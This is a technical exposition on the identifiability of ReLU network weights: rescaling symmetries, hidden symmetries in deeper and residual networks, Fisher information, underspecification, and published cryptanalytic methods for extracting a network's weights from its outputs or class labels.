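The theorem allows a faithful ranking of one trained model's features but shows that the ranking may change if the model is retrained on the same data. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce. A lender that uses only one of those models still has to explain that model's decisions, and the model may rely heavily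 on one of the tied features and hardly at all on the other.

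## Does the function a network computes determine its weights?

Retraining a model on the same data usually changes the function it computes, which is why its feature rankings can change too. Identifiability concerns the narrower case where two different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. If someone knows a network's architecture and its exact output for every possible input, can they work out its weights?

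The function a ReLU network computes never determines a single set of weights, because certain changes to the weights preserve the function in every such network. In some networks, including the two-neuron network, no other changes preserve it. Other networks allow additional changes, even when removing any neuron would alter the function. Nobody knows how common each case is.

### Rescaling a neuron

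The parameter settings that share a function form a fibre of the realization map, which takes each θ to its f_θ:

fibre of θ = {η : f_η = f_θ}.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) lists two trivial symmetries of ReLU networks. One reorders the neurons within a hidden layer. The other multiplies a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by some λ > 0 and divides its outgoing weights by λ, which preserves the function because ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z). A parameter setting is identifiable when its fibre, the set of all settings that compute the same function, contains only settings that these two changes can produce from it. Any other change that preserves the function is a hidden symmetry.

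Take λ = 4 for the first neuron of the two-neuron network. Its incoming weights become 8 and 4, its bias becomes −4, and its outgoing weight becomes 1/4:

f(x1, x2) = ¼ ReLU(8x1 + 4x2 − 4) − ReLU(x2 − x1).

At (1, 0.5) the first neuron now gives 6 instead of 1.5, and a quarter of 6 is 1.5, so the output is the same as before. The same holds at every input, because 8x1 + 4x2 − 4 is four times 2x1 + x2 − 1 and so always has the same sign. Changing these four of the nine parameters therefore leaves f unchanged.

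Each neuron has its own λ, which can be any positive number. The parameter settings that compute f therefore include a two-dimensional surface in the nine-dimensional parameter space, plus a second copy of that surface with the two neurons swapped. A negative λ does not work, because ReLU(−z) is zero wherever ReLU(z) is positive.

### Why no other change preserves f

Suppose another network with two hidden neurons also computes f:

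g(x) = v1 ReLU(a1 · x + b1) + v2 ReLU(a2 · x + b2) + c.

The graph of f consists of flat pieces that meet along creases, where the slope changes abruptly. One crease lies along the line 2x1 + x2 = 1 and the other along x1 = x2. A single neuron in g can produce a crease only along the line where its ReLU switches on, so g needs one neuron for each line. After reordering, the first neuron's weights and bias must be a multiple of (2, 1, −1), and the second's a multiple of (−1, 1, 0). Positive rescaling makes each multiplier 1 or −1.

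The change in slope at each crease then gives the neuron's outgoing weight v. Crossing the crease at a right angle increases the function's slope in that direction by v‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of the neuron's incoming weight vector. The increase is the same whichever side of the crease the neuron is active on, because the slope of ReLU(z) rises from 0 to 1 and that of ReLU(−z) rises from −1 to 0. For f, the increase is √5 at the first crease and −√2 at the second, so v1 = 1 and v2 = −1.

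The only remaining possibility is that g has one or both neurons reversed, with z replaced by −z. Since ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, reversing a neuron adds a linear term to the output.

| Neuron reversed | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| First | −2x1 − x2 + 1 |
| Second | x2 − x1 |
| Both | 1 − 3x1 |

Only the output bias c is still free. It can cancel only a constant change, but every change in the table varies with the input. So g cannot have a reversed neuron, c must be 0, and the two-neuron network is identifiable.

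This argument used f only on the unit square, which was enough because both creases cross the square. It also assumed that g has two hidden neurons. With three, g could split the first neuron into two identical neurons with outgoing weights 0.3 and 0.7, or any other pair that adds up to 1. The weights for the same function can therefore be identifiable in one architecture but not in a larger one.

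### When reversals cancel

A linear term can cancel if the network has more neurons. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with three:

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) + ReLU(−x1 − 1) + ReLU(−x2 − 1) − 6.

Reversing all three neurons and changing the output bias to −10 gives

ReLU(−x1 − x2 + 2) + ReLU(x1 + 1) + ReLU(x2 + 1) − 10,

which is the same function. At (0, 0), for example, both expressions equal −6. The reversal works because the three incoming weight vectors, (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), add up to zero. In general, for a network with one hidden layer, a set of reversals adds only a constant when the sum of each reversed neuron's outgoing weight times its incoming weights is zero. For the two-neuron network that sum is (2, 1) − (−1, 1) = (3, 0).

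Ramakrishnan proved that, apart from a list of trivial symmetries, the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z is the only source of redundancy in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. He also proved that the weight settings with only trivial symmetries are dense, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any setting. In his example, a slight change to one weight stops the cancellation. Settings with other symmetries require exact coincidences like this cancellation, so weights drawn at random would almost never have them.

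### Tanh networks and symmetries across layers

Mathematicians first studied the uniqueness of weights in networks with smooth activations such as tanh. According to Grillo and Montúfar, Héctor Sussmann showed in 1992 that a network can be redundant because a smaller one would compute the same function, and he gave conditions under which the weights of a minimal network are unique. In 1994, Charles Fefferman gave conditions under which a tanh network's function determines both its architecture and its weights.

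This uniqueness still allows trivial symmetries, which differ from those of ReLU networks. A tanh neuron cannot be rescaled, since 4 tanh(z/4) is a different function from tanh(z), but flipping the signs of its weights, as in Liu and Yang's experiment, leaves the network's function unchanged. A minimal tanh network with two hidden neurons therefore has eight equivalent weight settings, from two orderings of the neurons and four choices of sign, whereas the ReLU network has infinitely many.

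Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, describe a later result by Vlačić and Bölcskei that covers tanh networks of any depth. It traces all their redundancy to the single identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t), which always acts within one layer. ReLU networks also have symmetries that involve several layers at once. For example,

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

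Both sides equal x when x is between 0 and 1, 0 when x is below 0, and 1 when x is above 1. The left side is a network with two hidden layers and the right side is a network with one, so no change confined to a single layer can turn one into the other.

Zhang and Bölcskei found a complete set of rules for such changes by translating networks into formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, where a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. In this logic, "x or y" is min(1, x + y), "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1), and "not x" is 1 − x. A ReLU can compute each of these. One axiom equates "(x and not y) or y" with "(y and not x) or x", both of which equal the larger of x and y.

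Their theorem covers inputs between 0 and 1 and networks that meet a mild non-degeneracy condition. Two such networks compute the same function if and only if finitely many applications of the axioms turn one into the other. Networks with rational or real weights need extra axioms for division and scaling. The theorem gives a complete list of moves between equivalent networks, including networks of different shapes, but it does not identify which networks have only trivial moves within their own architecture.

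### Creases in deeper networks

To answer that question for deep ReLU networks, researchers extended the crease argument. Suppose the two-neuron network has a second hidden layer. Write n1 and n2 for the outputs of its two original neurons, and let a neuron in the new layer compute ReLU(n1 + n2 − 0.5). Its crease lies where n1 + n2 = 0.5:

- Below the diagonal x1 = x2, only n1 is on, and the crease follows 2x1 + x2 = 1.5 from (0.75, 0) to (0.5, 0.5).
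- Above the diagonal, both are on, and it follows x1 + 2x2 = 1.5 to (1/6, 2/3).
- At that point n1 turns off, and the crease follows x2 − x1 = 0.5 to the edge of the square at (0, 0.5).

The new crease bends where it crosses a first-layer crease, while the first-layer crease runs straight through. Apart from exact coincidences, when creases from different layers cross, the one that bends belongs to the later layer. Someone who knows only the function can use this rule to sort the creases into layers.

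The bends also give information about the weights. The new crease is perpendicular to (2, 1) below the diagonal and to (1, 2) above it. These vectors differ by (−1, 1), which is the incoming weight vector of n2, so the new neuron's weight on n2 is 1. The crease also shows that n2's orientation is correct. If n2 were reversed, only n1 would be on above the diagonal, and the new crease would be parallel to 2x1 + x2 = 1 there, but it is perpendicular to (1, 2) instead.

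David Rolnick and Konrad Kording turned this idea into a reconstruction procedure in 2020. As Grillo and Montúfar state it, the result requires a region of inputs where every crease is visible in the output and the creases of any two neurons in neighbouring layers cross. The function then determines every hidden layer up to trivial symmetries, except that each neuron in the last hidden layer could still be reversed, because no later hidden layer settles its direction. Algorithms that extract a network's weights by querying it locate the same creases. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) lists several of these algorithms.

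The visibility condition can easily fail. If the new neuron in the example is the only one in its layer, the output is constant wherever n1 + n2 is below 0.5. The two original creases cross at (1/3, 1/3), inside that constant region, so their crossing is not visible in the function.

These early theorems also compared a network's weights with only some of the other settings that might compute the same function. Grillo and Montúfar point out that Rolnick and Kording's result rules out a second setting only if it meets the same conditions on creases. Also in 2020, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert ruled out all generic alternatives, meaning settings without exact coincidences. Their result applies to networks whose layers never get wider from input to output and whose input and hidden layers each have at least two neurons.

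### An identifiable region in almost every architecture

Grillo and Montúfar removed both restrictions. They proved that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two has a nonempty open set of identifiable parameters, with no limit on the rivals. The output can have width one, so the two-neuron network's architecture qualifies. Because the set is open, all the weights of any setting in it can change slightly, in any direction, without losing identifiability.

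Grillo and Montúfar start their proof with generic settings. In a generic setting, the creases have no accidental crossings, such as three meeting at one point in the plane, and the products of the weight matrices have the highest rank their sizes allow. Almost every setting is generic, because the exceptions satisfy certain polynomial equations. Grillo and Montúfar show that all generic settings that compute the same function have the same visible creases, with the same order of dependence. So if one of these settings meets the conditions for reconstruction, they all do.

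They then rule out reversals in the last hidden layer. As in the table above, reversing a set of neurons adds a linear term, and the rank condition guarantees this term is not zero.

Next they construct a setting of the weights that meets the conditions. In each layer they place the creases nearly parallel, so that they do not cross one another inside a chosen region, and make the next layer's creases cut across all of them. They also make two neurons in the layer face opposite ways with overlapping "on" sides, so that at least one is on at every input in the region. This keeps earlier creases visible. One neuron would not be enough, because a neuron with a crease in the region is off on one side of it. Small changes to the weights preserve all these features, so the construction gives an open set rather than a single example.

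The last step excludes non-generic weight settings that compute the same function. For example, the creases of min{0, max{x2 − x1 + 1, −x2}} are three rays that meet at (1, 0). Grillo and Montúfar give three networks that compute this function, and in each one a different ray comes from the first layer, so the function does not determine which layer a crease comes from. But non-generic settings can produce only a lower-dimensional set of functions, so removing every setting that shares a function with one of them still leaves an open set.

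It is not known whether the theorem extends to layers of width one. After such a layer, everything the network computes depends on a single number, so the creases of later layers never cross, and the argument relies on those crossings. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of these architectures have no identifiable parameters, but they call this somewhat speculative.

### How many dimensions the functions have

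The theorem also shows in how many independent ways an architecture's function can vary. For a finite list of inputs, the rates at which each output changes with each parameter form a matrix. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the outputs can move. The functional dimension is the largest such rank over all choices of parameters and inputs.

The two-neuron network has nine parameters, so the matrix has nine columns. Scaling up the first neuron's incoming weights and bias, in proportion to (2, 1, −1), while scaling down its outgoing weight at the same relative rate changes no output. The second neuron has a rescaling of its own. Each rescaling gives a combination of columns that is always zero, so the rank is at most 9 − 2 = 7.

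Seven inputs are enough to reach it. One should be where both neurons are off, so that only the output bias matters. Three more should be where only the first neuron is on, and the last three where only the second is on. Neither group of three should lie on a straight line, so that each group separates the effects of one neuron's two weights and bias.

Grillo and Montúfar proved that the same count holds for every architecture that meets their width condition:

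functional dimension = number of parameters − number of hidden neurons.

A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 79,510 parameters and a functional dimension of 79,410, so by this measure very little of the network is redundant. However, the functional dimension is the maximum rank over all parameter settings, and the rank can be lower at some of them.

### An open set is not almost every network

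The word "most" in the title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper refers to architectures. They prove that each of these architectures has an open set of identifiable settings, but not how large that set is. An open set can be small or large. For example, the numbers strictly between 0 and 0.001 form an open set, and so do all the numbers below 0 or above 0.001. Grillo and Montúfar list the volume of the identifiable set as an open question, so we cannot tell from their theorem whether a particular trained network, or even a typical one, is identifiable.

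Settings that are not identifiable can also fill open sets. Suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer has negative incoming weights and a negative bias. Its inputs come from ReLUs, which never output a negative number, so it is always off and its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the function the network computes. Small enough changes to the incoming weights and bias keep them negative, so the neuron stays off. If every weight and bias were independently and equally likely to be positive or negative, a neuron with two inputs would be permanently off for this reason with probability 1/8. With 100 inputs the probability is negligible, although there are other ways for a neuron to stay off.

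Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, study less obvious redundancies in networks with two hidden layers. A first-layer crease cannot move if some second-layer neuron is on at some point along it. If every second-layer neuron is off along the whole crease, it is hidden and may have room to move. A network with one input shows how this works:

ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x + 0.5) − 1.5).

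The networks ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x + 0.5) − 1.5) both compute ReLU(x − 1). The first-layer crease is at x = 0 in the first network and x = −0.5 in the second, but neither crease appears in the output because the outer ReLU is zero there. The two biases can therefore vary together continuously without changing the function, even though both neurons contribute to the output.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues completely describe the fibres of generic parameters for a family of these networks that they call bottleneck architectures. This description leads to a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two parameter settings compute the same function. They also construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable by itself but the whole network is not, so checking a deep network one pair of layers at a time can miss a redundancy.

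### Minimal networks that are still not identifiable

The permanently off neuron is an easy case because one could delete it. A parameter setting is minimal when no network can compute the same function with fewer neurons in some hidden layer and no more in any other. Every identifiable ReLU network is minimal, since an unnecessary neuron would leave some weights free. This does not establish the converse, that deleting all the unnecessary neurons would leave a network with unique weights.

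Grillo and Montúfar proved that this is false for ReLU networks. Their counterexample uses two neurons in the last hidden layer that are always on. Let s and t be outputs of the previous layer, which are never negative, and let the two neurons compute

p = ReLU(2s + t + 1) and q = ReLU(s + 2t + 1).

Both expressions inside the ReLUs are always positive, so the ReLUs have no effect. Suppose the network has two outputs, one of which receives p and the other q. Now replace the first neuron with

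p′ = ReLU(2.1s + 1.2t + 1.1),

which equals p + 0.1q. The first output can recover p by taking p′ − 0.1q, so the network's function is the same as before. This is not a reordering or a rescaling, because the new neuron mixes the incoming weights of two old ones.

In general, let W be the matrix of the two neurons' incoming weights and biases, and V the matrix of their outgoing weights. Their contribution depends only on the product VW. For any invertible 2-by-2 matrix M, replacing W with MW and V with VM⁻¹ leaves this product unchanged, because M⁻¹ and M cancel. M must also keep both neurons always on, which it does if it is close enough to the identity matrix. M has four free entries, and two correspond to ordinary rescaling, which leaves a two-dimensional family of hidden symmetries.

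The network still needs both neurons. The theorem applies to architectures with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer including the output, and at least four in the last hidden layer. The smallest has layers of 2, 2, 4 and 2 neurons, with 28 parameters and a functional dimension of 22. The construction loses two dimensions to the mixing, so its functions form a 20-dimensional set. Removing a neuron from the first hidden layer reduces the architecture's functional dimension to at most 16, and removing one from the second reduces it to at most 18. Smaller networks can therefore compute only a lower-dimensional subset of the construction's functions. The construction's parameter settings whose functions lie outside that subset are minimal but not identifiable, and they form an open set.

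The same architecture can have one open region of parameter space where the function determines the weights and another where it does not, even though no neuron is superfluous in either region. Pruning every superfluous neuron from a network therefore does not guarantee that its weights are unique.

Always-on neurons can also make reversals possible. A reversal adds a linear term, and the two-neuron network was identifiable partly because nothing could cancel that term. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that changing the weights of linear neurons, which are on at every input they can receive, can compensate for it.

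### Polynomial, residual and transformer networks

Stronger theorems hold when the activation is a polynomial. The output is a polynomial in both the inputs and the parameters, so researchers can use algebraic geometry. As Grillo and Montúfar note, if one generic parameter setting of a polynomial network is identifiable, all generic settings are. The non-generic settings satisfy polynomial equations, so random weights avoid them with probability 1. Polynomial networks therefore cannot have one open region of identifiable parameters and another of non-identifiable parameters, as ReLU networks do.

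However, the proofs need activations of high degree. *Polynomial Residual Networks Are Generically Identifiable* (Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) considers networks without biases whose layers all have d neurons. It proves that reordering is the only symmetry of a generic setting if the activation is a generic polynomial of degree at least 10d² − 9d + 4. For a width of 10, this bound is 914.

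Dahlgren and colleagues themselves studied residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

f_l(x) = σ(W_l f_{l−1}(x) + b_l) + f_{l−1}(x).

They proved that, for a generic polynomial activation σ of degree at least five, a generic setting of the weights computes a function that no other setting computes, at any width or depth. Even reordering the neurons changes the function. In an ordinary network, swapping two neurons leaves the function unchanged if the next layer's weights are swapped to match. Here each neuron's output is added to one particular coordinate of the layer's input, so a swap would add the outputs to the wrong coordinates.

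The proof recovers the layers from last to first. The final output is σ(p) + u, where p is what enters the last activation and u is the output of the layer before. Since σ raises p to a high power, the terms of highest degree in the output can only come from p. Comparing degrees determines p and then u, and the same argument applies to u. The result is slightly weaker for some special activations. If σ(z) = z⁴, changing the sign of everything that enters a neuron has no effect, so L layers of d neurons have 2^(Ld) equivalent weight settings.

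These theorems assume that every layer has the same width and that each residual block contains a single layer. Many practical blocks have a hidden layer, whose neurons can still be swapped without changing the function. Practical networks also rarely use polynomial activations. Polynomials can closely approximate other activations over a limited range, but this does not extend the uniqueness result to ReLU networks, where the always-on neurons are a proven counterexample.

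For transformers, the architecture behind large language models, Grillo and Montúfar say only that researchers have started to classify the symmetries, citing a 2025 paper by Hoang Tran and colleagues. Standard attention layers have at least one continuous family of symmetries. Such a layer computes how strongly one word bears on another by multiplying a "query" vector Qx by a "key" vector Ky, which gives xᵀQᵀKy. Replacing Q with MQ and K with (Mᵀ)⁻¹K leaves this number unchanged for any invertible matrix M. Standard attention allows this kind of mixing for every setting of the weights, whereas a ReLU network allows it only when some neurons are always on. A uniqueness theorem for these transformers would have to treat these replacements as trivial symmetries.

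## How much do finite observations reveal about the weights?

Two settings of a network's weights may compute the same function, and then no observation can tell them apart. With only finitely many observations, there is a second ambiguity, because two settings may compute different functions that agree on every input observed so far. One more observation could tell these settings apart, but the existing data may not show which input to test.

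### Data that miss a neuron

Suppose every observation of the two-neuron network has x2 at most x1 and 2x1 + x2 at least 1. These inputs fill 5/12 of the unit square. The second neuron is off at all of them, so f = 2x1 + x2 − 1. A network with only the first neuron,

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1),

fits all the observations perfectly, however many there are. At (0.2, 0.9), however, f = 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and g = 0.3, so f gives class 0 and g gives class 1. The two functions differ wherever x2 is greater than x1, and their classes differ on a ninth of the square.

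The original architecture also computes g if the second neuron's outgoing weight is 0 instead of −1. Any other value of that weight would fit the data equally well. The data determine only the three coefficients 2, 1 and −1, while functions of this architecture can vary in seven independent ways. The full function determines this network's weights, so the ambiguity comes entirely from where the observations lie.

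### When finitely many observations are enough

Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, call a parameter setting identifiable from a set of inputs if every other setting with the same outputs on those inputs differs only by reordering neurons and rescaling weights. The set can be all possible inputs, a region or a finite list. The paper gives conditions under which a deep ReLU network is locally identifiable from a finite list, which means that the only nearby settings with the same outputs on that list are rescalings of the original.

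The seven inputs that gave the two-neuron network its functional dimension of seven are one such list. Any small change to the weights, other than a rescaling, alters at least one of the seven outputs.

A distant setting can still match all the outputs. Take two networks with one input and two hidden neurons:

p(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

q(x) = 2 ReLU(x + 0.5) + ReLU(1 − x) − 2

The networks p and q both output 0, 0.25, 0.75, 3 and 5 at x = −1, 0.25, 0.75, 2 and 3, respectively. The same kind of count as before shows that p is locally identifiable from these five inputs. But the networks compute different functions, since p(−0.5) = 0 and q(−0.5) = −0.5.

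Nine inputs, three inside each of the three straight pieces of p's graph, can rule out every such alternative to p. The graph of a network with two hidden neurons has at most two corners. If it passed through three points on a line without following the line between them, it would need both corners there and have none left for the gaps between the groups, where p changes slope. A network that matches p at all nine inputs must therefore follow all three pieces. It then computes the same function as p, and that function determines the weights.

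This argument relies on knowing how many neurons the network has. Three extra neurons could add a narrow spike between two observed inputs without changing the output at either. Without a limit on the network's size, no finite list of observations can determine its function.

For deep networks, Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions under which two networks that agree throughout a chosen set of inputs must have the same weights up to trivial symmetries, and so must agree on all other inputs too. Under these conditions, a network with zero average error over the whole distribution of inputs has recovered the true weights, up to these symmetries. Zero error on a finite training set is a much weaker condition. The restricted data above cannot meet such conditions, because f and g agree throughout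 that region but differ outside it.

### Noise and the Fisher information matrix

Measurements usually contain noise. Suppose each observation is f_θ(x) plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². Let J be the matrix whose entries are the rates at which each observed output changes with each parameter. The Fisher information matrix is

I(θ) = JᵀJ / σ².

For a direction u in parameter space, uᵀI(θ)u measures how strongly the observed outputs respond to a small step along u. If this number is zero for some nonzero u, then I(θ) is singular and the data contain no first-order information about the parameters along u.

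Rescaling makes the matrix singular for every ReLU network with hidden neurons, but this is harmless because each neuron's scale can be fixed in advance. The restricted data above cause a more serious problem. If the observations lie strictly inside the region, the matrix for the two-neuron network has rank 3, so the data give no information about six of the nine independent directions. Two of these are the rescalings. The other four leave the observed outputs unchanged but alter the function elsewhere. Three of them change the second neuron, and the fourth raises the first neuron's bias while lowering the output bias by the same amount.

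The usual large-sample formula for parameter uncertainty uses the inverse of I(θ), which does not exist when I(θ) is singular. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator with finite variance exists for a quantity that changes along a null direction of I(θ). A standard error for the second neuron's outgoing weight would therefore be meaningless. Predictions inside the observed region can still be accurate, because they depend only on the three coefficients that the data determine.

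A parameter can be recoverable even when the Fisher information matrix is singular. Suppose each observation is θ³ plus noise with standard deviation 1, and the true θ is 0. Different values of θ give different averages, so θ is identifiable. But the slope of θ³ at 0 is zero, so the Fisher information is zero too. A million observations determine the average to within about 0.001. Taking the cube root gives an error of about 0.1 in θ, a hundred times larger. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory studies models like this, where the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much the data must determine.

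### Nearly equal functions with very different weights

Identifiability also says nothing about how quickly errors in the outputs turn into errors in the weights. In a network with the same architecture as the two-neuron network, let

r(x1, x2) = 10,000 ReLU(x1 − 0.5) − 10,000 ReLU(x1 − 0.50000001).

The output is 0 up to x1 = 0.5, rises to 0.0001 over a distance of 0.00000001 and then stays there. It is always within 0.0001 of zero, so the function is almost the same as that of a network with all its weights set to zero. But its slope reaches 10,000. With two hidden neurons, at least one must contribute a slope of at least 5,000, which is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight. One of those weights must therefore be at least √5,000, or about 71, so no rescaling can bring all the weights close to zero.

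A steeper and shorter ramp brings the function even closer to zero but requires even larger weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a general theorem of this kind for networks of any depth, with any activation used in practice and at least three neurons in the first hidden layer. For each such architecture, there is a sequence of networks whose functions approach zero everywhere while any weights that compute them grow without limit.

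In response to this theorem, Elbrächter, Berner and Grohs argued that two functions should count as close only if both their outputs and their slopes are close, as measured by a Sobolev norm. By that standard, r is far from zero. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, they proved that closeness in this sense implies closeness of the weights, under some conditions on the parameters. A finite list of outputs cannot establish closeness in the Sobolev norm without further assumptions, because the slope can change between the observed inputs.

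Limiting the size of the weights rules out ramps like r, but some weights can still be hard to recover. If a neuron's outgoing weight is 0.0001, large changes to its incoming weights barely affect the output, so recovering them precisely requires very precise measurements.

### Recovering weights from chosen inputs

Someone who can choose the inputs has a large advantage over someone with a fixed dataset. For example, a single query at (0.2, 0.9) distinguishes f from g. Cryptographers have studied how much such queries can reveal about the weights, treating the weights like a secret key and the network like a cipher that anyone can run.

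These attacks find the same creases that the theorems for a fully known function use, by looking for points where the output changes slope along a straight line of inputs. A crease reveals its neuron's incoming weights and bias up to rescaling and a sign. The sign determines on which side of the crease the neuron is active. The attacker recovers the first layer this way, then the next.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, list the usual assumptions of extraction attacks. The attacker knows the architecture and can submit any input, including ones no ordinary user would send. The network uses only ReLU activations and calculates with 64-bit precision. Many real services would not meet all these conditions.

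In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used exact numerical outputs to recover networks with up to 100,480 parameters and 128 hidden neurons, but finding the signs of the weights took exponential time in general. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues introduced a polynomial-time method for finding the signs and demonstrated it on a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.25 million parameters.

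Several of these researchers had suggested that a service could defend itself by returning only the predicted class. Chen and colleagues developed the first method that works from class labels alone, which showed that this defence can fail. The method's computing time is roughly proportional to n × 2^(n² + n + k) for n neurons in k hidden layers. With two hidden layers, this expression is about 17 million for four neurons and more than 10^34 for ten.

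In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) proposed a polynomial-time method that uses only the network's labels, not its numerical outputs. It relies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the class changes. This boundary is flat except where a neuron turns on or off, so its bends reveal those points.

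The two-neuron network shows both the idea and a limit to it. Below the diagonal x1 = x2, its decision boundary follows 2x1 + x2 = 1. Above the diagonal it follows x1 = 1/3. The bend at (1/3, 1/3) is a point on the second neuron's crease, but a single point does not fix the crease's direction. For example, the network

ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x2 − 1/3)

gives every input in the square the same class as f. Both networks give class 1 exactly when 2x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > 1/3. Their outputs differ, however: at (1, 0.5) this network gives about 1.33 and f gives 1.5. So the numerical outputs determine the weights of the two-neuron network, but the labels do not, even if someone knows the label of every input.

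Networks with many inputs usually reveal much more. With 3,072 inputs, a first-layer crease is a 3,071-dimensional flat surface, and the decision boundary crosses it in 3,070-dimensional pieces. Two different pieces are enough to determine the crease. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a neuron that does not affect the boundary's shape.

The method was tested on a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons in four hidden layers. The network classified 52% of the test images correctly. The method recovered each layer's weights to high precision, usually 18 bits or more, and found the correct sign for all 832 neurons.

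However, the experiment did not run a whole attack from start to finish using only labels. The attack on each layer assumed that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly. To save time, the experiment also used slopes calculated from the network's actual weights, and it left out sorting the bends by neuron, which was estimated to take weeks. The experiment is good evidence that the labels contain the information needed to recover this network, but weaker evidence about how much work a complete attack would take.

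A counting argument gives a minimum number of queries. Allowing for rescaling, specifying every parameter to 18 bits takes about 17 million bits in total, and each query returns one of ten labels, which carries at most 3.3 bits. If the weights could take any values, any method would need at least about five million queries to recover them to that precision.

### Neurons that almost never turn off

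In October 2025, Ito, Miura and Todo challenged the polynomial-time claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* The method of Carlini and colleagues has to find bends for every neuron, so it needs inputs that turn each neuron on and others that turn it off. Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, then fed them random inputs. In each layer they looked for the neuron least likely to turn on and the one least likely to turn off. Both probabilities fell exponentially with depth.

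An attacker can miss a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing to the output. Missing one that is always on also makes the attacker get the next layer wrong, because that neuron affects every later layer. Ito and colleagues measured this by leaving out one always-on neuron in the ninth layer and trying to recover the tenth. More data reduced the error at first, but the error then levelled off above zero.

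If a neuron is on at every possible input, even unlimited queries cannot recover all its parameters, because changing the next layer's biases can cancel a change in the neuron's bias. If it turns off for one in a billion random inputs, the function may determine its weights, but an attacker is unlikely to find the inputs that reveal them.

Carlini and colleagues said that their method could fail in extreme cases unlikely to arise in normally trained networks. Their network had only four hidden layers, so the two results are compatible. The exponential trend was measured on particular networks with random inputs and is not a theorem, and a better way of choosing inputs might find the rare ones sooner. But Ito and colleagues also found that the existing method discovers a neuron's bends at a rate closely proportional to how often random inputs switch that neuron. Their objection is therefore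 strong against that method, but it does not prove that every method needs exponential time.

They also proposed working around the problem by inferring the missing neuron's effect from creases in the next layer. The recovered weights may differ from the originals, but the two networks give the same outputs as long as the neurons that seemed always on or always off stay that way. This changes the goal from recovering the weights to recovering the function on nearly all inputs.

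In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026), Ito, Miura and Todo reported what they believe is the first complete recovery of trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, for a total of 64 or 96 hidden neurons instead of 832. They mentioned that Carlini and colleagues had since added their own complete demonstration, but on an artificial network with untrained weights.

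The recovered networks agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were off on all or nearly all inputs. But random inputs look nothing like handwritten digits, so a neuron that almost never turns on for random inputs could still matter for real images, and agreement on real images could be different.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster way to sort bends by neuron. For the second layer of a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, the method took about four hours, compared with an estimated two months for the earlier one. Using only labels, it recovered the first two layers, up to the signs, and 26 of the 64 neurons in the third. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen,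 Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that recovered both the architecture and the weights of fully connected ReLU networks, but it needed exact numerical outputs.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Training fits weights to a fixed dataset, not to inputs chosen to reveal them, so different runs can produce different functions. With the restricted data from the start of this section, suppose the second neuron begins as ReLU(x2 − x1) in two runs, with outgoing weight −1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The neuron is off at every training example, so the gradient for its weights is zero and gradient descent doesn't change them. If training finds the right weights for the first neuron, both runs end with no error on the training data or on new data from the same region. At (0.2, 0.9), however, the network from the first run outputs −0.4 and the network from the second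 outputs 0.65.

Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks weights that don't help to fit the data. Here it would push the outgoing weight towards zero in both runs, so the two networks would agree on g, which gives the wrong class on a ninth of the square. Agreement between retrained models is therefore not evidence that the data have determined the function.

D'Amour and colleagues named this problem "underspecification" in 2020. They trained sets of models that differed only in choices such as the random seed and performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The models' results varied much more when they were tested under changed conditions, such as on distorted photographs or on eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. An ordinary test set cannot reveal such differences because it comes from the same source as the training data.

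Research on model multiplicity studies all the models that are about equally accurate. Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed two measures in 2020, both relative to a chosen baseline model. Ambiguity is the proportion of cases that at least one competing model classifies differently. Discrepancy is the largest proportion that would change class if a single competing model replaced the baseline. If f is the baseline and its competitors can have any outgoing weight on the second neuron, both measures are zero on the observed region. Over the whole square, the ambiguity is 1/2 and the discrepancy is 5/18, or about 28%.

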